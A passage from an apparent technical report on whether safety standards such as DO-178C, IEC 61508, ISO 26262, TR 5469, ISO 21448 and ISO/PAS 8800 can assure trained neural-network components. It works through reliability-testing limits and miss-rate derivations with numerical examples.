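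Under DO-178C, developing software to a level does not imply any failure rate, and safety assessors may not use levels as they use hardware failure rates. The table therefore does not show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. So when engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of single failures into the probability of a hazard, they leave out errors in conventional software.

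### Three billion hours without a failure

A number for software is not meaningless. The inputs to a program arrive unpredictably, so its faults show up at unpredictable times. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. Testers who want confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $\lambda$ have to run the program until a program as bad as $\lambda$ would have had a chance of only $1-C$ of getting that far:

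$$e^{-\lambda T} = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ and $C = 95\%$, the top of the fraction is about 3, so $T$ is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still take 340 years. If the program fails once during the test, the testers need about 4.7 billion hours. If programmers then repair it, they have a new program, and strictly the testers have to start again. For a minor failure, the target of $10^{-3}$ takes 3,000 hours, about four months.

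In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single failure would take 10 billion hours of testing on average, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

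They also ruled out the obvious ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from debugging. The failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and one can fit a curve to predict where it will end. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend held, the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

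Redundancy was the other candidate. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the three versions run once a second, and a majority vote decides the output. Each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculated that if they don't, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

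Testing can reveal dependent failures in unreliable programs, but very reliable programs fail too rarely for testing to establish that their failures are independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of testing, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability about 300-fold.

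One exception matters for some learned components. A program that handles one input a day needs far fewer correct answers to reach the same hourly target than one that handles ten a second. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 1.3 years for the once-a-day program instead of a million. Testers also need a quick way to know the right answer, which they have for a network that stands in for slow equations but usually not for one that finds objects in images.

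Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for $T$ hours without failure, should give it only about an even chance of surviving another $T$ hours. Confidence about a billion hours therefore needs something like a billion hours of evidence, or very strong prior grounds for belief. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, such as good engineering practice and the combination of several sources, and found that it helps but is not enough. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

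### What rigour can justify

Assigning software a level instead of a failure probability leaves open why anyone should believe that level A software meets the target in its row of the table. Strigini (2025) recalls that Littlewood raised this question with Airbus in the 1980s, when its sales material gave its computer-controlled flight system a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Littlewood asked how the company had turned a requirement into "a claimed fact".

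Nobody has shown by experiment that a given degree of rigour yields a given reliability, and Butler and Finelli thought nobody could, because the failures to be counted are too rare. The safety record of scheduled air travel, which Strigini calls remarkable, is evidence that the whole arrangement works. But pilots, backup systems and cautious design also contribute to that record, so it doesn't show how much the 71 objectives add.

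Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, whose later work with Bloomfield treats learned components as untrusted, gave a better justification for rigorous development by asking how likely a program is to contain no faults at all. Reviews, proofs and traceability provide direct evidence about that probability, but little evidence about how often a faulty program would fail.

Their argument concerns a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complicated. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect. If B has no faults, the system is safe whatever A does, so an accident requires that B has a fault and that A fails on the same occasion:

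$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times q_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the chance that A fails when called on, and $q_B$ is the chance that B contains any fault. If $p_A$ is one in 10,000, which testers can demonstrate, and $q_B$ is one in 100, the system fails at most once in a million demands. Multiplying is valid here because B either has a fault or has none before any input arrives, and a difficult input cannot change that. It was not valid for three voting programs because a difficult input can make faulty programs fail together. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which a faulty B fails every time A does.

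*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true probabilities, which nobody is likely to know, from those an assessor can justify. The assessor can multiply the justified probabilities only if doubts about channel A and doubts about channel B are not correlated, as they would be if both channels relied on the same mistaken requirement.

The idea also helps with a single program. If an assessor is 99% sure that the program has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, over one flight or a billion hours. No feasible amount of testing could support such a claim by itself. The weak point is the 99%, a judgement with little data to calibrate it. "No faults" also means only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

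### Levels with numbers attached

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment, attaches numerical failure limits to its four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that runs continuously must have fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1, and fewer than $10^{-8}$ at SIL 4. But in practice, engineers calculate these figures for random hardware failures, and for software the level mainly determines which development techniques the standard recommends.

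One of those techniques is statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Attaching a failure rate to the level does not make the software's reliability easier to measure. By the formula, demonstrating even the least demanding rate in SIL 4 takes 300 million failure-free hours, about 34,000 years.

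For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead limits failures per demand, and SIL 2 allows up to one in a hundred. Testers can support that figure at 95% confidence by running about 300 realistic demands without a failure. It would be quite practical to test a learned component in such a role this way, provided that the test demands resembled the real ones.

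### Does the precedent cover a model with a known error rate?

Regulators accept conventional autopilots even though nobody can show by testing that one fails less than once in a billion hours. The precedent clearly holds on this point for neural networks, which critics sometimes fault for lacking the same proof. Matching the effort of development to the severity of failure also makes sense for a frozen model, because its errors are systematic, like those of software. Conventional software can also enter service with some known defects if its maker records them in what DO-178C calls open problem reports and shows that they are acceptable.

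The precedent is weaker for trained models because assurance effort on them is less likely to end in a repair. When a tester of conventional software finds a wrong output, the developers look for the cause and normally repair it. If a tester of an obstacle detector finds 20 misses among 10,000 images, the developers may retrain it, but at some point they stop and accept a miss rate. When a fault in conventional software is left unrepaired, the open problem report normally describes the conditions that trigger it, so an assessor can work out what would happen to the aircraft. A miss rate of 0.2% doesn't give the assessor that information, because it doesn't identify which objects the detector will miss in service.

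The best theoretical defence of rigour also does not apply to such a model. Littlewood and Rushby's argument needs some chance that the component has no faults. A detector that has already missed objects in testing is known to have faults, so it cannot serve as channel B, although it could still be channel A. A network like those for ACAS Xu, which engineers can check against a table and correct, might in principle qualify as channel B.

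Both ways of thinking appear on a single slide in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's August presentation to the FAA on the draft aviation standard for machine learning. According to one bullet point, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, with open problem reports allowed. This nearly repeats Butler and Finelli's statement of the traditional view, that software "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". According to another bullet point on the slide, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

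The statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and one of the requirements is an error rate. A detector that may miss 10% of frames and misses 8% is then correct, even on the frames it misses. Engineers already write similar requirements for the accuracy and range of a sensor. But much of the safety argument then depends on the threshold, and somebody has to show that it is strict enough. An assurance level cannot show this, because it describes how carefully people worked. The committee limited its first issue to functions at level C or below and was aiming to publish in June 2026.

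### When misses come in runs

An error rate per frame also says surprisingly little about the danger unless one knows how the errors fall. Take a camera that feeds a detector several frames a second, and suppose that the detector misses an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000. One missed frame hardly matters, because the next will catch the obstacle. Ten missed frames in a row might mean a collision. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row would be

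$$(10^{-3})^{10} = 10^{-30},$$

which is so small that no aircraft would ever experience it.

Now add fog. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 comes from a foggy stretch, that the detector misses 90% of the frames there, and that it misses only one frame in 10,000 elsewhere. The average is still one in 1,000, so a test report that gave only the average would look the same. The chance of ten misses in a row is now about

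$$0.001 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-4},$$

or one in 2,900. The two answers differ by a factor of more than $10^{26}$, entirely because of an assumption about independence. It is the same mistake that Butler and Finelli warned of with three versions of one program, except that here the versions are successive frames and the same network judges all of them.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

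*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how to derive the threshold from the safety target. Ganesh Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to want both a development level and a numerical target for learned components, where conventional software has only the level. He justifies the number by arguing that each image has some probability of occurring, so wrong answers do too, though the same argument applies to any program. He therefore includes the network's errors in the fault tree, which standard practice does not allow for software.

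His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the loss of the warning counts as minor, with a target of $10^{-3}$ per hour. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. The fault tree shares out the target among the parts of the system. Missed signs get a budget of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight, and because a flight meets two such signs on average, Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$.
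2. Taxi speed, braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 frames in which to detect the sign. Ordinary code after the network confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 frames show it, so the system fails if the network misses 7 or more.
3. If the network misses each frame with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

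4. This reaches the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which brings the chance of failure to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

So, on paper, a network that misses one frame in ten can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. Pai also calculates that it takes 26,393 independent images from a representative set to check that the error rate measured in testing is close to the true one. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections, so the threshold depends noticeably on how engineers model the problem.

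Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, because successive frames show the same sign in the same light and the network has no memory that would make it answer differently the second time. He argues that the assumption may be used to set the requirements but not to verify them. He places random misses between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. He also says testers must check the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences against all the requirements, including the one for whole signs.

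That last condition matters most. A network might miss every frame of one sign in a hundred, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and never miss a frame of the others. Its miss rate per frame would be 1%, a tenth of Pai's limit, but the system would overlook one sign in a hundred, fifty times as many as the budget allows. The frame-level requirement is useful as a design goal and for rejecting bad networks early, but only a test on whole approaches to signs can show that the system meets its target.

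Such a test is feasible here. The formula for failure-free testing works for approaches as well as for hours, and a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. These approaches would have to be separate, with airports, weather and dirt in roughly the proportions that aircraft meet in service, because the miss rate depends on that mixture. If there were no pilots and a missed sign became catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion, the test would need three billion approaches.

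## Which requirements of functional safety standards fail for a trained model?

In practice, a safety level is largely a list of methods that developers have to use, so one can test whether existing practice can handle a trained model by trying each method on one. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada did this in 2017 and 2018 for ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC later did it for IEC 61508, the industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based. Many of the methods that fail are rules of programming style that nobody needs for a network. The serious failures are in methods that assume developers have a complete specification or people can read the implementation.

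### ISO 26262, method by method

About 40% of the methods that ISO 26262 lists for single units of software do not apply to a unit containing a trained model, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). The standard grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding, and for each level it marks software methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither. The paper counted 75 methods and assessed the 34 that apply to single units. Many carried over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box, as tests at boundary values do. Others needed adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers step through the code by hand, which they can't do with a network's weights.

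That 40% is less alarming than it sounds. Ten of the 34 methods are design principles that suit languages like C, such as avoiding recursion, limiting pointers and never using a variable name twice. These principles also fit some other mature programming styles badly, and the last cannot apply to a network, which has no variable names. About 14 of the 34 methods fail, so if all ten principles are among them, they account for most of the failures.

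The naming rule exists to help people find bugs by reading, and that purpose still matters for a network. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted the standard to state the purpose of each rule and accept any established technique that serves it. A year later, however, two of them still found no generally accepted design principles for making a trained model readable. Most of the highly recommended methods that carried over unchanged were for the lower ASILs, so fewer carried over where the hazard was greater.

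In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues found fewer problems elsewhere in ISO 26262. They argued that its existing failure analysis still applies because a fault in a network's training data or structure, like most software faults, can only cause a wrong output for some input. This is true, but it does not address the FAA's concern that nobody may be able to list those wrong outputs in advance. Salay and colleagues also wanted ISO 26262 to count harm that occurs without any malfunction as a hazard, for instance when a driver stops watching the road because the steering assistant seems so capable. ISO 21448, then still in preparation, now covers some of these hazards.

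Salay and colleagues' firmest recommendation was that ISO 26262 not encourage the use of networks trained end to end to steer a car from raw sensor data. The standard assumes that engineers divide software into small units with stable functions. An end-to-end network has no such units, and any internal structure researchers find in it can change arbitrarily after retraining.

### Two missing things

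Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every software requirement in the standard. They now counted 83 methods, including eight coding guidelines, and worked out how much of the checking would survive if developers lacked a specification or could not interpret the model. Highly recommended methods counted double, and the results are averages over the four ASILs:

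| Situation | Share of review and analysis methods that still work | Share of testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The ACAS Xu networks belong in the bottom row, while a pedestrian detector usually lacks both things. Salay and Czarnecki gave no figure for that case, but a method that fails when one is missing should also fail when both are, so at most 26% of the review methods and 52% of the test methods would remain usable. The percentages rest on two researchers' judgement of each method, and they measure the share of methods that are usable, not how much safety each one contributes.

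For some requirements, the detailed findings show more than the percentages do:

| Requirement in ISO 26262 | Does it work for a trained model? |
|---|---|
| Specify the unit's behaviour completely | Only in part; the researchers ask for the strongest partial specification and for written requirements on the data |
| Follow design principles for source code | No |
| Detect and handle errors in the surrounding architecture | Yes, though plausibility checks reach only as far as the partial specification |
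| Measure structural coverage | Not directly; developers would need substitutes such as coverage of neurons |
| Inspect the unit by hand | Only if people can interpret the model |
| Test in conditions close to the real ones | Yes, and it matters more |

One ordinary testing requirement is especially awkward for trained models. At every ASIL, developers have to treat each failed test of a software unit as serious and assess it, whereas a very low error rate would be acceptable for hardware. The developers of the obstacle detector with 20 misses would therefore have to explain every miss.

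Salay and Czarnecki proposed twelve new requirements to fill the gaps. Several concern the data and the training, and another requires checking why a test passed. For example, if the pictures with pedestrians in some collection of images happened to be brighter, a detector that relied on average brightness would do well on test images from the same collection without having learned what pedestrians look like.

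A partial specification is a rule that covers unlimited cases without defining the whole function, such as "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall". Developers can use this rule to clean their data, steer training and reject false detections in operation. A rule that identifies pedestrians is harder to write. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in a standing posture is very likely a pedestrian, but a program must recognise a leg to apply this rule, and nobody has a complete definition of a leg either. The rule also does not cover people in wheelchairs.

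They also proposed a rule for the start of development. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely and meet it acceptably with ordinary code, they have to do so. "Detect all obstacles within 10 metres" would be programmed, while "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" might need a network. The networks in ACAS Xu had a complete reference, yet the rule would favour an exact compressed table there and keep networks for functions where nobody can check them as thoroughly. This is sensible if programming is always the safer choice, but it means approved networks will typically be harder to check.

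These two analyses examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which the 2018 edition replaced, so their counts may not fit the current text. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* repeated their main complaint in 2025, citing the 2017 analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how newer automotive guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, moves the focus from the implementation to data and tools. According to this paper, the remaining gap is that the guidance assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time. The statistical methods that the framework proposes for closing this gap apply largely to both learned and ordinary components, though problems such as overfitting need extra care.

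### IEC 61508 and opaque software

Other standards build on IEC 61508, including those for machinery and the process industry. *AI at work* (2021) found that it "does not consider the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning systems". The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence in its tables of software techniques as a way of correcting faults while a system runs. It makes no recommendation for or against this at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, though developers may still use such a technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry covers only this use, so it gives no guidance on, for example, a trained network that recognises people.

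The other techniques are a larger obstacle. Peter Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that they cannot handle software whose internal structure nobody can analyse. Standard checks mostly work for older AI programs that apply explicit logical rules, so the problem is opaque software rather than AI as such. Statistical testing suits neural networks better because it does not require analysing their internal structure, but Ladkin calls its use for safety-related software controversial.

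For years the usual advice was to keep AI out of the safety function. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI, according to *AI at work*, referred designers of safety-critical AI machines only to classic devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam of light.

### Three classes and six levels

The ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence addressed this question in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements. Ladkin warns that courts may still treat such a document as a description of good professional practice.

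The committee sorts AI technology into classes by what existing functional safety standards can do for it:

- Class I: developers can build and review it with the existing standards.
- Class II: the existing standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- Class III: the existing standards do not suffice, and nobody knows extra methods that would.

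It then combines the classes with six levels of use. At A1, the AI is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically. At A2, it is part of the system but cannot make such decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that developers use only while building the system. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it has no effect on it.

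The resulting table, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in an identical national edition, has 18 cells, but from level A1 to C the answer depends only on the class. The existing standards apply to Class I, an "appropriate set of requirements" applies to Class II, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Developers have to work out the Class II set themselves, and it may differ from level to level. At level D the existing standards apply to every class. Level D is the only level where the model may go on learning in service, although elsewhere the committee says only that such systems need very careful consideration at the higher levels.

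### A hydrogen forecast and a warehouse truck

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand the situation better. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function, so the framework places the model at level D. The existing standards then apply regardless of the model's class.

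One can doubt this placement. The committee's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act. Suppose that without the model the shutdown has to act once every ten years, and that it fails on one demand in 100, the most that SIL 2 allows. The expected number of accidents is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001\ \text{per year}.$$

Now suppose the forecasts are sometimes too optimistic, so operators leave leaks they would otherwise have stopped, and the shutdown has to act once a year. The number rises tenfold to 0.01, although the shutdown is as reliable as before. Wiring the model separately does not isolate it if people act on its output. At level C the model's class would matter, and the committee knows of no adequate methods for Class III.

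A driverless warehouse truck with a camera network that detects people and applies the brakes is a harder case. The network belongs at level A1 because it makes safety decisions by itself. The committee divides such a component into its elements. The C++ libraries that do the arithmetic are Class I, since engineers can review them like any other code, but a deep learning model is "more likely" Class II or III.

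To justify Class II, the truck's developers would name the properties they want at each of three stages (acquiring data, training, and producing outputs), choose methods that address them, and set criteria for accepting the results. The data might have to include people crouching behind pallets in the warehouse's real lighting. Training might have to produce networks that behave alike from different random starts. The finished network might have to stay below a limit on missed people per approach. The developers then have to argue that the criteria together reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If the argument holds, the network is Class II, and otherwise it is Class III. The committee provides no threshold for when the argument holds, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same truck.

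### A controller is not an oracle

Ladkin objects to the picture of AI behind the scheme. On his reading, the committee imagines a model that stores knowledge, which he compares to an oracle, and an ordinary algorithm that queries it. This picture fits a system that reads medical scans, but he argues that it does not fit a controller.

Ladkin's example is adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, for instance in battle. In this kind of adaptive control, a neural network receives the same sensor readings as a conventional controller, and its output modifies the commands to the actuators that move the aircraft. The sensors then register how the aircraft responds, and the cycle repeats. The network could also keep learning in flight. According to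 two specialists he quotes, the verification method was to simulate a very large number of randomly chosen flight conditions.

Ladkin sees an "irreconcilable difference" between an oracle, which returns a prediction, and a controller, which returns commands. This is the weaker part of his case because, as he concedes, the committee mentioned prediction only as an example of an output. His argument about where the knowledge lies is stronger. In the wording he quotes, the algorithm is like a software library and plays no safety role of its own, so IEC 61508 can often deal with it. The adaptive controller, however, contains the network and is one of the main things safety depends on.

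The published text differs from the wording that Ladkin quotes, which may come from a draft. In the published version, trained parameters hold the knowledge, and the model is the formula that computes an output from them. A controller network with fixed weights fits that description quite well. Only his objection about the loop remains, and the committee partly agrees with it, since it mentions in a note to its three-stage diagram that the diagram leaves out feedback loops.

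The loop matters because it determines how much harm a given error does. Suppose that $x_t$ is how far an aircraft's bank angle is from the intended one at step $t$, in degrees. From one step to the next the loop keeps a fraction $a$ of the deviation, and the network's error $e_t$ adds at most 0.1 degrees:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le 0.1$$

If the errors are always in the same direction, the deviation grows towards $0.1/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.5$ that is 0.2 degrees, and with $a = 0.99$ it is 10 degrees. The network is equally accurate in both cases, but only the first is harmless. An assessor who knows the network's accuracy on separate inputs therefore still needs an analysis of the whole loop, like the one Bak and Tran made for ACAS Xu. Control engineers have done such analyses for decades, so the gap is more in the committee's scheme than in established practice.

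NASA's controller learns in flight. At levels A1 to C, the committee's table allows only training during development, so it has no route for this design, whatever the controller's class.

### Do the classes settle the dispute?

The classes mostly restate the dispute over whether learned components need new safety paradigms. Class I is defined as whatever the existing standards can handle, so the claim that frozen networks need nothing new becomes the claim that they belong in Class I, and people then disagree about the classification instead. The FAA's 2024 position, that the existing regulations are adequate but the software guidance is not, corresponds roughly to Class II. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, which treats the network as an untrusted black box and relies on something outside it for protection, is closer to Class III.

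Under this scheme, a neural network can fall within the existing standards. The committee accepts that engineers may treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters after training. The ACAS Xu networks come close to this, at least at the points where the table supplies the right answer. But the committee expects most frozen deep networks to fall into Class II or III, so freezing a network does not by itself make it an ordinary software component. The class depends on what engineers can find out about a particular model, and it can change as methods improve.

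It is still unclear what a developer has to show for Class II, but a successor that sets requirements could settle this. The committee is turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. It registered the first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The British standards body BSI lists the same scope as for TR 5469. The entry from the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3*, adds that engineers should use the examples together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the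 committee intends to supplement IEC 61508, not to replace it.

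## Does safety of the intended functionality fill the gap?

Carmakers already have a standard for harm that happens when nothing has broken, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF. It applies to a detector that works as built and still misses a pedestrian, so people who want to extend existing practice often cite it as the part that ISO 26262 lacks. Critics accept most of its concepts, but they doubt that anyone can finish the search for dangerous situations, or that developers know how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a target for one network.

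### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, which are departures from the intended behaviour, and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives potholes as an example. If developers never specified that the car must slow for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction, so nobody following ISO 26262 will derive a safety requirement from it.

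ISO 21448 covers such omissions as insufficiencies of specification, along with performance insufficiencies such as poor vision in low sun. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from either kind of insufficiency. ISO gives three examples of causes: the system perceives its surroundings wrongly, it reacts badly to variations in its sensor input, or its decisions are unexpected. ISO says these factors matter "in particular" for machine learning, and it explicitly assigns insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to this standard.

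An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a situation that exposes it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a highway road sign for a car ahead. The sign is the triggering condition, and the system's inability to tell it from a car is the insufficiency.

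### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian in clear daylight, whom the car reliably detects | Area 2: a pedestrian in low sun, whom the car sometimes missed in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd situation that nobody considered and the car handles well | Area 3: an odd situation that nobody considered and the car handles badly |

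Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3 by repeating a cycle:

1. They describe the function, identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain.
2. They look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
3. If the car's response to a condition is not acceptable, they change the system, restrict where or when it operates, hand control to the driver, or make misuse less likely.
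4. They test the known scenarios, and then look for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances.
5. They estimate the remaining risk, decide whether to release the function, and keep monitoring it on the road.

When a long test drive reveals a new hazard, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. A successful change to the system moves the scenario to Area 1. Monitoring after release continues the search for new hazards, and ISO added a clause on this monitoring in the 2022 edition.

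### A pedestrian in low sun

Suppose a self-driving car in a city brakes for pedestrians that its camera network detects. The maker accepts at most one collision with an undetected pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. This acceptance criterion and the example's other figures are invented.

The developers list low sun ahead of the car as a possible triggering condition. They estimate that the car spends 1% of its driving time in such light, and that during this time a pedestrian steps into its path once every 1,000 hours. In tests, the network misses 5% of these pedestrians for too long to stop. If every such miss leads to a collision, low sun alone causes

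$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{collisions per hour},$$

which is five times what the maker accepts from all conditions together. The developers could restrict the function so that it doesn't operate in low sun. They could also add a radar. If the radar detects 98% of the pedestrians that the camera misses in this light, the rate falls to $10^{-8}$, a tenth of the acceptance criterion.

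The two sensors together should now miss 0.1% of pedestrians in low sun. By the formula for failure-free testing, about 3,000 separate low-sun encounters without a miss would support that figure at 95% confidence. To demonstrate the whole criterion by driving alone, testers would need 30 million hours without such a collision. Knowing the triggering condition makes the test practical, but the 3,000 encounters provide no evidence about fog, costumes or people lying in the road. The remaining $9 \times 10^{-8}$ has to cover those conditions and every condition that nobody has listed. The developers also need evidence for their estimates of how often the sun is low and how often people step out.

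### Why proponents see an extension

Engineers would go through the same steps in this example if the detector were hand-written, or were a radar with a blind spot, instead of a neural network. This is the core of the proponents' case. SOTIF does not require a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because the developers test how the car behaves in stated conditions. It also lets them deal with known errors without removing all of them. This answers, at least in principle, one of the serious difficulties with ISO 26262's list of methods.

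In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) argue against writing a separate standard for learned components, because they expect it would take a lot of work and might contradict existing standards. Instead, they assign each machine-learning activity to a document that ISO 26262 already requires, following the example of SOTIF, which complements ISO 26262. They start with the concept for the whole vehicle function rather than the software unit, and illustrate the scheme with a lane detector. ISO 26262 often names a test method without defining it in detail, so they think engineers could define equivalent methods for learned software.

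All four authors work for exida, a functional safety company, so they have an interest in keeping established practice. Their scheme specifies, for example, where a company should record the requirements for a dataset. But it doesn't specify how good the detector has to be, because they leave detailed guidance on performance and pass/fail criteria out of scope.

In their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) take a middle position that amounts to a large extension of existing practice. They conclude that current methods can't deal with the challenges of AI systems and that assurance has to become data-driven. Developers of a trained model make many assumptions about the world only implicitly, through their choice of data, so they also need data to check those assumptions. Yet Ullrich and colleagues describe the change as gradual, since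 existing functional safety standards already combine performance with safety.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 changes

In December 2024 ISO published an extension of this kind, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before it has agreed on a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that fall outside ISO 21448 because they don't need to interpret the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

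The largest additions concern data. Under ISO 26262, developers go from requirements through design and implementation to verification. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same sequence to the dataset, followed by validation and maintenance. In the low-sun example, the developers might require enough images of pedestrians against the sun, in varied clothing and at several distances. They would plan where and when to record them, then check that the collection meets the requirement.

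Such a check can reveal a serious shortage that the size of the whole collection would hide. Suppose that a maker collects 100,000 images at random times, that 1% show low sun, and that 5% of those include a pedestrian. Only 50 images then show a pedestrian in low sun. Even if the network gets all 50 right, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6% of such pedestrians.

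ISO/PAS 8800 also has clauses on confidence in the software used for training, on safety analysis of the AI system, and on retraining and re-approving a model after release. It includes a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning and guidance on which parts of a neural network system count as software units. It therefore keeps much of the old structure, with new content.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to build its own assurance argument, a structured case for the safety of its AI elements, instead of providing method lists as detailed as those in ISO 26262. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed process or product requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. This gives developers freedom but leaves assessors with more to judge. Two companies could both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and choose very different tests and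 thresholds for their pedestrian detectors.

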